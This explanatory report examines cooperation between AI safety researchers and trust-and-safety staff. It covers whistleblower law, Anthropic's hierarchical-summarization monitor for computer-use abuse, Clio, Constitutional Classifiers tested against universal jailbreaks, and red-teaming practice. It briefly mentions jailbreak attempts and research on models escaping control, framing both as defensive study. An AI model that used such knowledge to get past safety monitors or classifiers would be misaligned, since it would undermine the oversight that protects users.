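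Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires some large companies to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. Its head reports directly to the board, can warn it about risks, and can't be removed without the board's approval. The compliance officers must check that the company identifies the risks its service creates for society and takes reasonable steps to reduce them.

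Article 41 applies only to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. A platform in this sense stores its users' content and makes it available to the public, which a private conversation with a chatbot does not do. But a chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine, and in 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature. If the Commission designated only that feature, OpenAI could argue that much of what ChatGPT does falls outside the rule.

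Even where the article applies, it gives an independent say only to the compliance officers. A trust-and-safety analyst would benefit only if those officers asked for the analyst's evidence. They might ask if they needed it for the company's yearly risk assessment, but they could also rely on reports from department heads.

Whistleblower laws protect people who go outside the normal chain of command. California's law on advanced AI bars developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A danger is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

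An alignment researcher who tests whether a model can escape control would probably qualify, as would an analyst who investigates attempts to make biological weapons. An analyst who thinks a chatbot is handling suicidal users badly probably wouldn't, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents. That analyst would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That law offers little help if the company's decision was dangerous but lawful.

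Evans would extend the Right to Warn principles, which current and former employees of leading AI companies proposed in 2024, to the whole technology sector. Under these principles, companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would create a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They would also support open criticism and not punish people who go public after other routes have failed. The principles would cover an analyst's worry about suicide as well as a researcher's worry about an AI escaping, as long as the company accepted that both were about risk.

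## Do differences in standing keep the two groups from working together?

Differences in standing can make cooperation harder, but they don't prevent it. Anthropic has published several projects that combine safety research with trust-and-safety work. Many of the obstacles between the two groups would remain even if their pay and prestige were equal. The evidence of cooperation comes from Anthropic's own publications, while the evidence of conflict comes mainly from a company that sells safety services and from studies of AI developers in fields such as health care.

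### How one harm passes between the groups

Safety researchers need realistic examples of abuse, clear rules about what counts as abuse, and evidence of what users do after a launch. Trust-and-safety staff can supply all three. In return, they need classifiers (models that sort harmful content from harmless), tests of new models, and changes to the models.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues explain in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) that a user who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm. Click farms defraud advertisers by generating fake clicks on their ads.

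An analyst might notice fraud when dozens of accounts give Claude the same odd instructions. The analyst collects examples, and policy staff write a rule that separates fraud from legitimate testing. Researchers then use the examples and the rule to build a detector.

Anthropic's detector works in two stages because no single click looks suspicious. A model first briefly summarizes each interaction, which may include long documents and screenshots. It then reads hundreds of summaries from one user and reports on the overall pattern, rating how harmful it seems and citing the interactions that support its conclusion. If a reviewer in Safeguards agrees that the pattern looks harmful, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Their decision determines what happens to the user, and researchers also learn from it whether the detector was right. Researchers could later use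 the confirmed cases to test the next model or train it to refuse.

This exchange can fail at every step. The analyst may ban the accounts, close the ticket and never tell a researcher. If the rule is only "no fraud", two reviewers may judge the same account differently, and the researchers will build their detector on contradictory examples. The detector may flag so many website testers that reviewers stop trusting it. Or it may work well, but the people who train the model have more urgent problems and leave the model unchanged, so the analysts ban the same fraudsters again next month under new names.

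Low standing could cause some of these failures, for example if a researcher ignores an analyst's message because it comes from operations. But an analyst may also just not know whom to tell.

### A vendor's account of turf conflicts

An undated article by Alice, which sells safety services to AI developers and online platforms, gives an unusually detailed account of conflict between the groups. It describes a trust-and-safety leader at a large multinational company in early 2023, during the technology layoffs. She had set aside money for generative AI safety, then discovered that the company had given the job to a new responsible-AI department. Her budget and staff shrank dramatically. Alice writes that it has since seen the same thing happen to many trust-and-safety leaders at major technology companies.

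Another of its contacts managed a small trust-and-safety team of investigators and moderators. When his company asked the team for advice on model safety, the team bought services it didn't fully understand. It also refused to introduce its vendors to the company's AI safety team because it feared being cut out. The company eventually removed the trust-and-safety team from the project anyway.

Secrecy caused trouble at one large corporation, where a senior trust-and-safety executive didn't know which department handled AI safety. Alice explains that companies tell few employees about upcoming AI launches because the news can move their share price, which often leaves trust-and-safety staff out of the discussion.

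Alice has a commercial interest in these stories because it is a vendor, and it advises trust-and-safety staff to direct AI safety teams to "the right vendors". It may have been one of the companies that the manager refused to introduce. The people and employers are anonymous, and the AI safety teams don't give their side.

Independent support is weak. David Sullivan, who runs the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, told Frazier and colleagues that AI safety, responsible-AI and trust-and-safety teams have different backgrounds, report to different people and, he thought, don't talk to each other enough. Vykhrest, who used to work on digital safety at TikTok, writes that the AI safety and trust-and-safety communities often hold parallel conversations. Both come from trust and safety and want its experience to count for more. The lack of contact they describe is easier to believe because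 people outside Alice have noticed it too, but they don't confirm that budgets moved or that anyone hid a vendor.

It is at least plausible that the two groups compete for the same work. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues note in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) that many trust-and-safety roles resemble jobs in responsible AI. When two departments can do similar work, either could lose it to the other. Google, for instance, moved most of an ethics team into trust and safety, which is the opposite of what Alice describes.

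Low standing also only partly explains the hidden vendors. According to Alice, the team didn't understand the basics of model safety, so the company had a reason to rely on someone else. Fear of losing the work then kept the team away from the people who could have taught it those basics.

### What happens to work without prestige

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), the best-known study of neglected work in AI, is about data. It draws on interviews with 53 people who built AI for uses such as cancer detection, lending and wildlife protection. Of these, 23 were based in India or worked mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. The interviews took place between May and July 2020 and lasted about 75 minutes each.

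The researchers, who worked at Google, looked for what they call data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes growing trouble later. They found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. Interviewees said that new models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while careful data work was slow and hard to notice. The paper's title quotes an interviewee who worked on health care in India.

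One team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. The patrollers meant to use it said the predicted places were wrong, and the team then learned that its data left out most of the attacks. A safety researcher could make the same mistake by training a fraud detector on the scams that are easiest to find, without asking the analysts what is missing.

The figures give less support to an explanation based on status than the title suggests. Sambasivan and colleagues sorted the cascades by cause:

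| Cause | Share of all interviewees | Share of those in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| Developers lacked knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | 25% |
| Developers and their partners had conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 12.5% |
| Organizations documented their data poorly | 20.8% | 12.5% |

Of these, conflicting rewards are the closest to a difference in standing, and they affected only two of the 16 Americans. Some people who collected data elsewhere were in a far weaker position than an analyst in San Francisco. A community health worker in India saw no reason to collect good data because she earned 3,000 rupees a month regardless of its quality.

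The interviewers talked to developers, so they heard about the data collectors secondhand. Because nearly all the data work they studied had low prestige, they couldn't compare it with similar work that people respected. The study makes it plausible that AI companies neglect what analysts know, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Later research has found related problems. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) reports that the researchers' partners saw the value of AI against hate speech but often gave less thought to the difficult data work behind it. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) cites interviews with ten people who worked on datasets at one organization. They considered quality a priority but had no shared definition of it, and often checked it by looking through examples as they saw fit.

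*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) comes closer to safety work. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Companies often did this just before a release, when it was too late to change the basic design, and few of the testers drew on research about users. One man on a team of four at a major social media platform said that each of them watched for assigned keywords and that their discussions never went beyond those keywords. If his job was limited to looking for known kinds of abuse, he would probably not have had new kinds to report to researchers.

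An outsourced tester recalled that a client's leaders were furious about his team's attacks and ordered the team to stop, because they wanted the defenders to win. His low standing may have made it easier to give that order, but managers who dislike bad news might treat a respected researcher the same way. The interviewees are also a poor match for staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, since more than half had under a year's experience and several were university researchers.

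### Who takes part at Anthropic, and who gets credit?

Anthropic treats some research on misuse as part of alignment. In a job advertisement for an alignment researcher, it listed "Safeguards Research" among the Alignment Science team's topics, alongside work on controlling future AI. Safeguards Research includes defenses against attacks and automated systems that detect risks.

One of the company's joint projects is Clio, a system that groups conversations by subject so that staff can see how people use Claude without reading every conversation. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe several kinds of misuse the system uncovered. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but a few authorized trust-and-safety staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them.

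Clio also helped improve Anthropic's classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared these ratings with how often the classifiers had flagged similar conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for résumé help and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. An analyst working through a queue of flagged conversations could notice some of the false flags, but would not see the abuse that the classifiers missed.

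The clearest example of shared credit is the computer-use project. Sumers and colleagues published it on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and the post lists five of its 17 authors as leaders of the policy and enforcement work, which included designing the human review. One of the five, Brian Clarke, also co-wrote the Clio paper. These publications give policy and enforcement staff a public record of their work, which usually only researchers have.

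Credit for Anthropic's classifier research is harder to interpret. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) attributes the first system to Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a way around a model's protections on almost any subject, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system monitors users' messages and the model's answers and blocks content that may be harmful. Policy knowledge is essential to the system because someone has to decide what counts as harmful.

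*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the improved system, lists 27 authors. Four of them also worked on the computer-use post, but none of that post's five policy and enforcement leads is on the list. Other policy staff may be on it, or the project may have needed less of their help. The list includes Jan Leike, who once co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, so at least one prominent alignment researcher doesn't consider defenses against misuse beneath him.

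These projects show that cooperation is possible, but not how common it is, because Anthropic has little reason to publish papers about projects that failed when teams stopped cooperating. Its staff judged 96% of the computer-use summaries accurate enough to assess harm, but that figure measures how well the tool works, not whether the analysts felt like equal partners.

### Barriers that equal pay wouldn't remove

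Privacy rules can keep the two groups apart regardless of rank. When Anthropic uses Clio to study general usage, the system discards very small groups of users and removes summaries that contain private details. Safety investigations skip these protections because staff need to trace abuse to particular accounts. Only a few authorized people can therefore see the results, so an analyst may be able to read conversations that a famous researcher can't. The analyst could give the researcher an invented example instead, but it might leave out the detail that made the real case dangerous.

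The groups also use the same words differently. To a trust-and-safety analyst, a "policy" is a rule, but to a researcher who trains models by trial and error, it is the way a system chooses its actions. Ren and colleagues found that some testers used "red teaming" to mean hunting for security flaws, while others meant judging a system's answers. Kelley and colleagues began their workshops for trust-and-safety experts with a lesson on generative AI, reasoning that people could contribute without knowing the technical details. A company could cheaply give its analysts a similar lesson and have them teach researchers about abuse in return.

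Separate managers and deadlines are harder to fix. If a researcher asks an analyst to label 600 conversations at two minutes each, the work takes 20 hours, or half the analyst's week, and the analyst's manager sees only a longer queue. The researcher may need the labels before a training run begins on Monday, while the analyst has to stop a scam today, so each could refuse to help the other even if they respect each other completely.

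A company could test the effect of status by comparing how quickly researchers answer requests from enforcement analysts and from safeguards engineers. Both groups work in trust and safety, but the engineers probably have technical titles. If researchers answered the engineers sooner when the problems were equally urgent and well documented, status would be a likely reason, though familiarity with technical language might also explain some of the difference.

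### Joint teams, rotations and shared authorship

A joint team gives researchers and analysts one goal and, ideally, one manager. Vykhrest wants experts in subjects such as child development to work with researchers throughout a product's development, instead of only testing it at the end. She thinks Anthropic and OpenAI already include such experts in their safety teams. Alice reports that one large technology company was forming a red team within trust and safety to test generative AI for the whole business, which would put trust-and-safety staff in charge of work that researchers also do.

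Analysts on a joint team still need technical help and may have to wait for it. Anthropic wants its safety evaluations analyst to help design tools that let non-technical staff create their own tests. With such tools, an analyst could turn ten bad conversations into a test in an afternoon, without first having to persuade an engineer that the conversations matter.

In a rotation, an analyst could spend three months with a research team, or a researcher could spend two weeks reviewing cases, and each would return knowing whom to ask for help. Rotations would disrupt operations more than research, because a research project can often wait two weeks but urgent cases can't. If only analysts rotated, they might also use the program to leave trust and safety, and the team would lose the people who had learned the most.

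Sambasivan and colleagues recommend shared rewards, such as joint publications, and say employers should count data collection and documentation toward promotion. But they also found in interviews that the leaders of partner organizations sometimes gained publications or press attention while the frontline workers who collected the data did not. An AI company could repeat this by naming the head of enforcement on a paper and leaving out the reviewers who labeled the cases. Some reviewers may prefer to be left out, since being named publicly can attract harassment, so the company would also need a way to credit them internally.

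In *Bridging Boundaries*, Menking, Elswah and colleagues (2025) offer advice on research partnerships between universities, companies, governments and charities. They recommend that partners agree on goals and roles, and they point out that the work of coordinating everyone often goes unnoticed. Their advice comes from their experience with separate organizations, but it probably applies within a company too, where a researcher may want a new finding and an analyst may want to reduce scams quickly.

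None of these works tests whether joint teams, rotations or shared authorship improve cooperation at an AI company. A company could test joint teams by choosing 20 kinds of abuse, assigning ten of them at random to joint teams for six months, and handling the rest as before. It would then compare the two groups on the time from an analyst's first report to a better detector or model, and on how often the abuse came back. With 20 cases, it could detect only a large difference. It should also check the queues the analysts left behind, because a faster fix for click farms does little good if reports of other fraud go unread.
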